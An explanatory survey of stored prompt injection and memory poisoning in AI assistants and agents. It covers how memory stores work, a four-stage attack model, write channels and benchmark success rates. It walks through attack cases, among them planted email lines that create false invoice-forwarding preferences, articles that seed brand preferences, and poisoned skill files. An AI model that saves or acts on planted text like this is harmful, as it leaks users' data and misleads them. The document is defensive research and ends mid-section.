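# Vulnerabilities in AI applications that persist across sessions and between users

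## How AI applications carry information from one session to the next

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots are applications built around such a model. Many of them now keep information between sessions, such as a note that the user is vegetarian, a summary of last month's work, or a record that the user once clicked "allow". This makes the applications more useful, but it also means that a mistake or an attack in one conversation can affect another conversation days later, sometimes one with a different person.

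The application, not the model, stores this memory. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and ordinary use of a deployed model does not change them. The application provides the continuity a user notices by building a new input for every request. This input, called the context, is all the text the model receives when it produces a response, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any memories the application has looked up and the results of any tools.

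Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude AI models, explains that the programming interface is stateless, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with each new message. The program can include assistant replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no record of its own to check them against. Anthropic is testing one exception, a message thread that its servers store between requests and that expires five minutes after the last one.

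An agent is an application that lets the model act as well as answer. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model emits a structured request, such as one to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that open files, partial plans and half-tested guesses are lost when the window resets unless the application has saved them outside the model.

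A session is one conversation or task run, after which the application discards the working context. Persistent state is anything the application keeps after the session ends and may use later.

### One invoice, two sessions

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an assistant to deal with a supplier's email. The application opens a session and puts the developer's instructions, the owner's saved memories and the request into the context. The model outputs a request for the email, and the software fetches it and adds its text to the context. The email has a line near the bottom about where copies of invoices should go. The model treats the line as worth remembering and saves a preference that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. When the session ends, the application deletes the context, including the email, but the saved preference remains in a database.

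A week later, in a new session, the owner asks the assistant to bill a customer. The application looks up the owner's preferences and adds the sentence to the context. The model sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the address.

Memory works as intended if the address belongs to the owner's accountant, but the steps are the same if it belongs to a thief. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces its benchmark of attacks on agent memory with nearly this case. An assistant without memory that follows the planted line may leak one invoice, but with memory the false preference can apply to all future invoices, long after the email has left the context. In the second session, the model receives a statement about the user, with no sign that it came from the supplier's email unless the application recorded its source.

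### What applications keep, and who can write to it

Such memories are only one kind of persistent state. The main kinds differ in who can change them and whose sessions they appear in.

| Kind of state | Who or what can write it | Whose sessions use it | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User memories | The model or a memory manager, drawing on conversations and on whatever the model read in them; the user, by editing | The same user's | In the context from the start, or after a search |
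| Conversation summaries | A model, when the context fills up or on a schedule | The same conversation's, or all of that user's later ones | In the context, in place of older text |
| Workspace files | Anyone with write access to the project, and the agent itself | Those of everyone who runs an agent on the project | Rule files load at the start, other files when the agent opens them |
| Retrieval databases | Whoever can add documents to the collection | Those of every user whose searches cover it | A search finds a match |
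| Caches (saved results that spare the application from repeating work) | The application, automatically | One user's or many users', depending on how the developer labels the entries | A new request matches an earlier one |
| Tool settings | Users and administrators | Those of everyone the setting covers | The surrounding software applies them |
| Stored approvals | A user or administrator who answers a permission request | Later sessions of that user, project or organisation | The software consults them before it acts |

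People other than the user may also be able to add to an assistant's memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on. Anyone who can email the user can therefore put text where the memory system may retrieve it.

The mechanisms in the last two rows differ from the rest because ordinary software enforces them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes instructions in a rule file, which shape what the model does but cannot guarantee it, from settings that block a command, which the client program enforces whatever the model decides. Claude Code also remembers some of the user's answers, which can stay in effect after the reasons for them no longer apply. The first time a project's rule file imports files from outside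 the project, Claude Code shows a dialog asking the user to approve them. If the user declines, the imports stay off and the dialog does not appear again.

### Users, tenants and shared agents

A user is a person whose requests the application answers, usually through an account. A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data a shared service must keep separate from that of others. If two competing law firms subscribe to the same legal assistant, each firm is a tenant with many users. A shared agent, such as an assistant in a team's group chat, serves several users from the same persistent state.

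A single agent can combine state from several of these levels. Claude Code reads one instruction file that covers everyone in an organisation, another that a project's team shares through version control, and others that belong to one person. It joins them into one context, where a colleague's line and the user's own are both just text. Consumer assistants also divide stored information. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate memory space for each project. In business accounts, an owner cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, but can switch memory off for the organisation, which deletes everyone's entries at once.

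The developer's code maintains these boundaries, not the model. In the design that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the model always requests files under the same path, /memories, and the developer's code maps that path to real storage, such as a separate directory for each user. If the code serves the wrong directory, the model has no independent way to detect the error.

### Loaded every time, or fetched when needed

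AI applications load some stored information into every session. At launch, Claude Code loads the full rule files from the working directory and the directories above it, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model has written for itself. It loads a rule file in a subfolder only when the model reads something in that subfolder. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent starts with only the names and descriptions of skills, which are stored procedures for particular tasks, and fetches the body of a skill if it judges the skill relevant. Ordinary workspace files enter the session only when the agent opens them.

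Larger stores depend on search. The most common method turns each stored item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the items closest to the current request. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, notes that such a store can return what is most similar to a request but has lost the links that show what caused what. For example, a user who asks why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Some products also do not search on every turn. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it seems likely to improve the reply.

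Retrieval often misses relevant material. Zhang and colleagues used 19 histories of earlier coding work, linked to 48 later tasks, to measure how much of the shared material reached every related task on the first attempt. The figure was 79% for MemOS, the best memory system they tried, and 58% for Mem0, another widely used one. A bad entry in a searchable store may therefore go unused for a long time, while a bad line in an always-loaded file is present in every later session.

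A model does not always follow the rules loaded into its context. The same researchers tested nine rules in four runs each, varying the software and how the rules were delivered. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md and ignores one named AGENTS.md, and when they renamed the file, three of the rules went from four successes in four runs to none. One rule, which depended on the model respecting a stated order of priority, failed in every run, even when the software loaded the file properly.

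### Two designs for memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, sort memory systems by what writes the memories. In the first design, the model calls a memory tool. In Anthropic's version, the interface automatically adds an instruction telling the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing, the application returns file names and sizes, and the model opens the files that seem useful. Later it may ask to create, edit or delete a file. The model only makes requests, which the application carries out, so the developer can inspect or refuse a write before it happens.

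In the second design, a separate memory manager, often another language model, reads the conversation and afterwards selects what to keep. Mem0 works this way. The model that talks to the user doesn't have to manage memory, and the manager can draw on many conversations and revise old entries. Pulipaka and colleagues stress the drawback that the manager runs on its own schedule, after text from an outside document has already entered the conversation, so a defence cannot intervene immediately. A developer can still filter what the manager proposes to store, but the filter has to work from a conversation that already mixes outside text with the user's own words.

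OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on when their consumer assistants save memories. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving memories during chats, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process a year later and built its main memory system on it in June 2026. One aim was to keep entries current, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip after its date. Anthropic used to rebuild a summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an August 2026 announcement, Claude now saves topics during the conversation and shares them with Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the summary, but Claude's memories now remain after the conversation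 they came from is deleted, as saved memories in ChatGPT can.

The choice of writer does not determine what triggers a write or what shapes the text written. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. For example, when a full context window forces the application to summarise the history, the length of the text triggers the write, and the summarising model, following its prompt, determines what the summary keeps.

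Pulipaka and colleagues reduce both designs to two equations. The first describes writing:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of memories before the session. U is the user's input, itself a pair (q, d), where q is what the user asks and d is any material that comes with it, such as a document or web page. W is the writing mechanism, either the model with its tool or the manager. It takes the input and the existing memories and produces new ones. The sign ∪ joins the two sets, and M′ is the memory afterwards. The second equation describes a later session:

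y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects the memories in M′ that seem relevant to U′. G is the language model, which generates the response y from U′ and the selected memories.

In the invoice case, q is the owner's request, d is the email, and W produces the sentence about copies. A week later, U′ is the request to bill a customer, R picks out the sentence, and y includes the extra copy. The email d does not appear in the second equation, so it can affect y only through M′. W receives q and d together, and the notation does not mark which of them a new memory came from. The union sign is a simplification because it only adds memories, while a well-designed system, as Du describes it, also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes memories.

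### Why outside text can act as an instruction

The thief's version of the email works because of prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct if a user types it, as when a visitor persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the developer's rules. It is indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. A prompt injection is stored if its influence stays in persistent state and takes effect in a later session.

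Prompt injection resembles an older weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models can't make that separation, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

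Developers label the parts of a context by role, such as user text or tool output, and train models to give the roles different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how strongly these labels affect the model internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. But when text that sounded like a user appeared under a tool label, the probes mostly classed it as user text, so style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

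Training has nonetheless made some models much harder to compromise. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, summarising a December 2026 TechCrunch story, gives results from the testing company Gray Swan on 15 indirect injection attacks. The probability of compromise was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. However, Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers who adapted to their target came close to 100% success on models with near-perfect benchmark scores. They attribute this to models learning to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track who is speaking. If they are right, a model could do very well on a fixed set of attacks and still be compromised by a new one.

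## What makes a prompt injection persistent

An ordinary prompt injection ends with its session. If a hidden line in a web page makes an assistant recommend the wrong hotel, the application discards that line with the rest of the context, and the attacker has to reach the user again to get another result. A stored prompt injection lasts longer because the application keeps something derived from the attacker's text. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, describe it as a process with four stages, and an attack has to complete all of them:

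1. **Injection.** Text from an untrusted source enters the application during one session.
2. **Persistence.** Something derived from that text survives in persistent state when the session ends.
3. **Return.** The application puts the surviving material into the context of a later session. (Xie and colleagues call this incorporation.)
4. **Activation.** The material changes what the model says or does in that later session, in the way the attacker wanted.

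The stored version of an injection doesn't have to repeat the attacker's words. In the invoice example, a line in a supplier's email became a sentence about the owner's preferences. The attacker also doesn't need to know what the user will ask later, or be present when they ask it.

The second and third stages are separate because the model receives only the memories that retrieval selects, as in the equations of Pulipaka and colleagues. A false entry can therefore stay in storage for months before it affects anything, if it ever does.

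Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who has no special access but can send a message, publish a page or plant text in something a tool will read. The attacker can't edit the database directly or force the application to retrieve an entry. Some earlier research, such as the AgentPoison attack on agents' knowledge bases, gave the attacker direct write access, which removes the first obstacle. Success rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

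Under this definition, the usual terms describe different properties of an attack, so several can apply to the same one. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text got in, "memory poisoning" describes which store it corrupted, and "stored" describes how long its influence lasts. The thief's email in the invoice example is an indirect injection, a case of memory poisoning and a stored injection. A stored injection can also be direct, as when a member of a group chat tells a shared agent to remember a false rule that later misleads a colleague.

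Slightly earlier, *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divided similar attacks into injection, storage, trigger and execution phases. In the trigger phase, a condition such as a keyword or a date activates the stored text. Xie and colleagues replaced this phase with the text's return to the context, which a researcher can check in a log.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

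Suppose an agent copies an attacker's instructions into a project file that no person or agent has opened since. The text has survived, but the attack is incomplete because the text has not returned to any context. That could still happen if an agent opens the file later.

A malicious email that stays in the user's mailbox is a less clear case of persistence. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares prompt injection to conventional malware, counts it as persistence if the application keeps consulting the mailbox. Xie and colleagues require the first session to leave something behind, so on a strict reading of their definition, an assistant that reads the same email in two sessions has suffered two separate indirect injections. The harm to the user may be the same, but the remedy differs, because clearing the assistant's memory would not remove the email.

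A false memory can also return in a later session and have no effect. For example, an entry might claim that a shop never gives refunds. If the model receives the entry but checks the shop's policy page and answers correctly, the memory poisoning succeeded but the stored injection failed. This can be hard to judge, because a model may reject a false entry in its answer while the entry still slightly changes how it searches or ranks things. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by checking for the attacker's specific goal, such as a tool call with particular arguments. Their results count a memory that disrupts the answer in some other way as a failed attack, even if the user is worse off.

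A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is not a stored injection if its effect ends with the chat. But many applications save chats so that users can return to them. *Thread*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, covers malicious instructions that last for the rest of a conversation thread, which may run over several sessions. If the application rebuilds the context from a saved transcript, the transcript is persistent state and the jailbreak can meet all four conditions. The entry also covers shared threads, such as a Slack channel where one person's message can affect how an agent responds to everyone else.

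Poisoned training data can last longer than any memory entry and affect every user of a model. But it acts through the model's weights and does not return as text in the context, so it fails the third condition. MITRE lists it as a separate technique. The two problems are becoming more similar, however. Sotiropoulos (2026) observes in *Agentic Security* that the industry increasingly adapts agents by giving them memories instead of retraining them. This moves risks that used to belong to fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) from a controlled process into products that are already running.

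A true preference, such as the business owner's own request to copy invoices to her accountant, is the hardest case to distinguish from an attack. The last three conditions also hold when a memory feature works properly, so only the first, an untrusted source, makes the process an attack. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of cross-session injection, describes the reverse case, in which an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone.

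The wording of the entry doesn't show whether it is legitimate, so the application needs provenance, a record of where an item came from and who authorised it. It needs both parts because the accountant's address may well have arrived in an email from the accountant before the owner asked the assistant to remember it. Xie and colleagues say that distinguishing legitimate changes to stored information from manipulation is still an open problem.

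### Two comparisons with older software attacks

Stored cross-site scripting is an attack on websites. For example, an attacker posts a forum comment containing code. If the forum saves the comment and inserts it unchanged into its pages, every visitor's browser runs the code as though it were part of the forum's own code, with that visitor's access to the site. As with a poisoned memory, the attacker writes the text once, and the harm occurs when someone else loads it through a service they trust.

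The comparison does not extend to the remedy. A forum can replace characters that mark the start of code, such as angle brackets, with equivalents that the browser displays but does not run. This works because web pages have a fixed grammar that determines which characters begin a script. Natural language has no such boundary between data and code, the same obstacle that David C found in the comparison with SQL injection. An attacker may not even need an instruction. A false stored note that a hotel has closed can redirect a booking, though it contains no command for a filter to recognise.

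Stored prompt injections differ from malicious code stored on a forum in two other ways. The forum sends the browser the attacker's code exactly as stored, whereas a memory system may have paraphrased the attacker's text. The browser also runs the code on every visit unless something blocks it, but a language model may follow a stored sentence in one session and ignore it in the next. Someone reasoning from web security would therefore overestimate how reliable stored injections are and how easy they are to filter out.

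Xie and colleagues' second comparison is to taint tracking, a method of following untrusted data through a program. The software marks data from outside sources, along with anything the program copies or computes from it, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command. In the invoice example, it would mark the address in the supplier's email, follow it into the preference database, and stop the assistant before it sent anything to that address.

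In an ordinary program, each step has known inputs and outputs, so fixed rules can carry the marks from one to the other. A language model, however, produces each word from its whole context. If its output inherits the marks of everything it has read, one outside email taints everything the model writes afterwards, including the harmless parts. If only copied text keeps the mark, a paraphrase removes it. Taint also records where text came from but not the sender's intent, so the accountant's emailed address would carry the same mark as the thief's.

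### Where attacks fail

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench to measure the stages separately. It has 486 test cases in e-commerce, travel and finance. The agent has a persistent memory, a workspace of files and 14 tools, and runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

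Each test starts with a fresh sandbox. The agent receives the attacker's content and may save something. The researchers then end the session, delete its conversation history and keep only the state of the sandbox. They open a new session with an innocent request. They compare the stored state before and after the first session and inspect the agent's tool calls to see whether it saved the content, then use retrieval logs to check whether the content was later retrieved. When the outcome is explicit, such as a particular tool call, they use fixed checks to determine whether the attack worked. A language model judges the rest, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 98% of a random sample.

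The end-to-end rate is the product of the three stage rates. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in e-commerce, the agent saved the attacker's content in 97.5% of attempts, 98.7% of the saved items returned, and 68.8% of the returned items had the intended effect:

97.5% × 98.7% × 68.8% ≈ 66.2%

The mean end-to-end rate over all models and domains was 41.9%. The table gives that mean and some of Xie and colleagues' individual results.

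| Model and domain | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Activation rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, e-commerce | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GLM-5.1, travel | 56.8% | 95.8% | 88.7% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, travel | 90.1% | 78.1% | 63.2% | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.1, e-commerce | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, e-commerce | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
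| Mean of all models and domains | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

(The three stage rates in the bottom row multiply to about 43%, because a mean of products generally differs from the product of the means.)

In the travel domain, attacks on GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 failed at similar rates overall, but at different stages. Of every 100 attacks on GLM-5.1, about 43 failed because the agent never saved the content, 2 because the content never came back, and 6 because it came back without the intended effect. For MiniMax-M2.7, the same three causes accounted for about 10, 20 and 26 failures.

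If an attacker found a phrasing that both models saved every time, and the later rates stayed the same, the end-to-end rate would rise to about 85% for GLM-5.1 but only to about 49% for MiniMax-M2.7. The later rates might not stay the same, since the content that GLM-5.1 refuses to save may also be content it would have ignored later. Even so, a developer who saw only the measured end-to-end rates would think the two models needed the same protection.

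The reasons for failure also varied by stage. When the agent saved nothing, it had explicitly refused in 71.3% of cases. When saved content did not return, the agent had usually not searched its memory at all (79.4%). When content returned but had no effect, the model had most often kept to its existing criteria for the decision (52.7%). Failing to search memory is a weak defence, because the agent misses true entries as well as false ones, and a developer who fixes the problem will expose the agent to more attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's low activation rate may have a similar explanation, since a small model may make poor use of stored information, whether true or false.

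The mean of 41.9% describes these five models under test conditions. Domain averages ranged only from 40.0% to 45.0%, but individual models ranged from 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B in travel to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance. Every test begins with the agent already reading the attacker's content, so the mean doesn't account for how likely a real user's agent is to encounter it.

### Exposure authority and execution authority

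Xie and colleagues explain their results with two kinds of authority that stored information can have. Exposure authority determines whether the information enters a later context, and execution authority determines how strongly it then affects the model's reasoning and actions.

How reliably stored information comes back depends on where the application keeps it. Items in state that the application always loads came back 100% of the time. Items that the agent had to search for came back about 50% of the time, because the agent had to decide to search and the search had to find them. An item is therefore about twice as likely to come back if it ends up in an always-loaded file, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should be loaded every time.

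*The Promptware Kill Chain* similarly distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval, where reactivation is probabilistic, from persistence in always-loaded memory, where reactivation is guaranteed. Always-loaded memory does guarantee that the injected text returns to the context, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack works. In XSPI-Bench, about a third of the items that returned did not produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

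Execution authority depends more on what the attacker is trying to change. Attacks succeeded 73.6% of the time when they introduced false facts, 35.5% when they tried to change the agent's actions, and 6.8% when they tried to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model can accept a new fact as background knowledge without giving anything up. To change an action, the stored text has to alter how the agent uses its tools, and to change a preference, it has to override the agent's existing criteria for choosing. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5 mini. In the travel domain, every false-fact attack on it succeeded, and none of the attacks on its actions or preferences did.

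These are end-to-end rates, so part of the gap may come from agents refusing to save some kinds of content. The detailed figures are also noisy. Many are multiples of one ninth, such as 11.1%, 55.6% and 77.8%, which suggests each is based on only about nine cases. In finance, preference attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 41.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points over three runs. The advantage of facts over preferences is too large for this noise to explain, but 6.8% is not a reliable upper limit.

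The benchmark also uses "preference" more narrowly than in ordinary use. A preference attack tries to bias a choice the agent has to make, such as which of several products to recommend, when the agent already has grounds for choosing. The false invoice address is stored as a preference, but it adds an action and doesn't compete with anything the owner asked for, so it probably belongs with the action attacks. Xie and colleagues single out such side effects as especially hard to control because the user's task still succeeds, as it does here when the invoice reaches both the customer and the thief.

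The high rate for facts is a problem for defences that look for instructions. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source injection filters, which missed at least 85% of the attacks in the session where the content first arrived.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the problem

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, is one of two organisations whose classifications security teams are most likely to meet. In December 2025 it published a list of ten risks for AI agents. The sixth, ASI06, is Memory & Context Poisoning. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, describes this risk as poisoning that changes behaviour long after the original interaction. The list separates it from ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which hidden prompts redirect an agent, and from ASI08, Cascading Failures, in which false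 signals spread through automated systems.

ASI06 covers more than stored prompt injection. Sotiropoulos includes the short-term context window as well as long-term stores such as summaries, retrieval databases and caches, so an attack confined to one session can qualify. ASI06 also overlaps with ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. In one ASI09 example, a poisoned memory entry, which falls under ASI06, leads an assistant to declare a supplier payment safe, and an employee then approves the fraudulent payment.

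MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), which covers manipulating an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. It has two sub-techniques: *Thread*, which covers long-running and shared conversations, and *Memory*, which covers changes that carry over into future chats and explicitly includes those made by direct or indirect injection. *Memory* is the closest match to stored prompt injection in either classification, although altering the memory is enough to meet its definition, even if nothing later goes wrong.

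OWASP and ATLAS differ in how they classify attacks that change an agent's settings. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, treats a flaw in Claude Code as a clear example of ASI06. The malicious content reached the agent's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that the surrounding software runs automatically. A hook can run without returning any text to the model's context, so that part of the attack falls outside the four-stage definition. ATLAS has a separate technique for altered configuration files, AML.T0081, and an analyst using ATLAS would probably record the incident under both numbers.

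MITRE also grades the evidence for each ATLAS technique. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, it rated context poisoning and both its sub-techniques "Demonstrated", one grade below "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

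## How outside text becomes a stored memory

Suppose a user uploads a magazine article about coffee machines and asks an assistant to summarise it. A manufacturer has planted an instruction in the article, written as if the user had typed it, to remember that the user prefers its brand. The model writes the summary but also requests a new memory recording that preference, and the application saves it.

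A month later, the user asks which coffee machine to buy. The application retrieves the false memory, and the model recommends the manufacturer's brand, which looks like ordinary personalisation. The user never expressed the preference, and the memory contains no reference to the article.

Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. The planted lines in this example contain an explicit instruction to save a memory, but text can also enter memory without such an instruction.

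### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write long-term memories.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the text saved |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to save something, from the user or from text that the model mistakes for the user's | The command itself |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule in the developer's instructions, such as "save useful information" | The model's judgement |
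| Compaction (summarising the history to save space) | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model that follows it |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement about which steps to keep |

The coffee article uses the first channel. An attacker can use the second by stating a falsehood as a plain fact of the kind the model should keep under the policy. An attacker can use the third by repeating a claim in different words throughout a long document, so that the summarising model treats the claim as important because it is repeated. A long document can also help fill the context window, which gives the attacker some control over when compaction happens.

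The fourth channel produces skills, the stored procedures that some agents write for themselves. A file might describe a routine set-up task that includes downloading a configuration from the attacker's server. If the agent saves the task as a skill, it will repeat the download whenever it uses the skill. Some agents also revise their skills after each use, treating every step that ran without an error as a good one. These agents may add steps that depend on the harmful download.

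### Nine structural weaknesses

Dash and colleagues trace these attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which text came from which source when several share a context. Two more are in the developer's prompts, which contain vague rules about what to save and instructions for summarising that don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

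The other five are in the surrounding software:

- It saves whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first.
- It mixes all sources in one context.
- It lets outside text influence when compaction happens.
- It doesn't inspect new skills.
- It lets an agent's self-improvement reinforce a bad skill.

Developers can reduce most of these vulnerabilities without waiting for a better model, but each fix protects only some of the channels. For example, a stricter rule about which facts to save does not stop a harmful skill.

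### MPBench

Dash and colleagues measured the attacks with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in seven areas of work, including email, web browsing and calendars. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task that exposes it to the planted text, and a judge model checks whether any stored entry contains the attacker's instruction. In the second, a user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects that instruction.

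The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. They report an average attack success rate of 50.46% and an average retrieval success rate of 41.05%. The attack success rate measures only how often the agent saved the instruction. The retrieval success rate is the share of saved instructions that the agent later retrieved and that changed its behaviour.

Neither average describes either agent well:

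| Agent | Write rate | Saved instructions that changed later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Because the model was the same, the difference must come mainly from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy about what to save and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memories at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model calls a search tool. (One type of attack, on skills, applied only to Hermes.)

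The agents differed most on false facts that contained no instruction. Hermes saved 64.50% of them and OpenClaw saved 8.33%. OpenClaw most often saved commands that took effect only after the user said something like "yes" or "sure" (67.89%), probably because the user really had just agreed to something. It saved only 18.25% of immediate commands, but once saved, these were about three times as likely to affect its later behaviour. Overall, the two kinds of command succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9% for delayed commands and 8% for immediate ones.

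In the benchmark's email, Slack and web cases, the agent was given the content directly instead of fetching it with a tool. The content came in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. A deployed agent may get no such warning, so its write rate could be higher.

### An attacker who controls only a document

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one attack in more depth, on six leading models. Their attacker can change part of a document that the user will give to the assistant, but has no other access. The attacker can't see the model's weights, the developer's instructions or the user's existing memories, and takes no part in the later conversation.

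The attack also has to work on documents the attacker has never seen. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings for a reusable template and explain why attempts failed, while a second model served as the target. This produced 30 candidates, which they tested on two Claude models to choose one. They then rephrased each false memory to resemble requests a user might later make, so that a search would be more likely to find it.

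The evaluation paired 700 documents with 700 attacker goals. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, patents and computer code. Five hundred goals were behavioural, such as attributing a false brand preference, political belief or medical condition to the user. The other 200 concerned an agent's actions, such as leaving a safety clause out of job offers. A write counted as successful only if the saved memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

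The researchers tested both memory designs, the memory tool and the separate manager.

| Model | Behavioural goals, memory tool | Behavioural goals, manager | Agent actions, memory tool | Agent actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
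| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but its write rate was still 64.2% for behavioural goals, ten times its rate for agent actions. The content of the goals explains part of that gap. When the researchers, acting as the user, asked Sonnet to save a sample of the agent-action goals, it agreed to save only 56.5% of them, while the other models agreed to save at least 81%. The attack may also have been weaker on agent-action goals because the researchers developed its template using only behavioural goals. Write rates also depend on the provider's prompts and tools, so the table does not measure the models alone.

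When Sonnet saved nothing, it often refused openly, telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. It did this in 41.9% of such cases for behavioural goals and 61.2% for agent actions. The other models refused openly in at most 15% of cases and usually answered the question without mentioning the planted text. That user's memory was still protected, but the user didn't learn that the document was hostile and might need removing from a shared folder.

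The model's resistance also depended on the attack. An earlier attack, disguised as a customer review, got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the behavioural goals, while the new template succeeded 99.8% of the time. Testing with the earlier attack alone would have made GPT-5.5 seem nearly immune.

### Why a separate manager lowered the write rate

The manager had a lower write rate than the memory tool in all twelve comparisons. (The paper's discussion makes DeepSeek an exception by giving its behavioural rate with the tool as 82.2%, but the results table has 96.2%.)

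In these experiments, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document. The attack therefore worked only if the assistant repeated the false claim in its answer and the manager then selected that claim for saving. If the manager read the full conversation, including documents, the assistant would not need to repeat the claim.

The write rate depended heavily on the manager. The researchers ran the same conversations through five small models acting as managers. Averaged over the six assistants, the write rate was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main results use Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so they probably overstate the risk for applications with a more selective manager.

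### When a false memory comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use separately from writing. Sonnet wrote memories for only 6.5% of 200 agent-action goals, so following only the successful attacks would have left 13 memories to study. To get more, they asked each model to save 400 of the study's attack goals, which produced memories in the model's own wording. When a model refused, they used another model's version.

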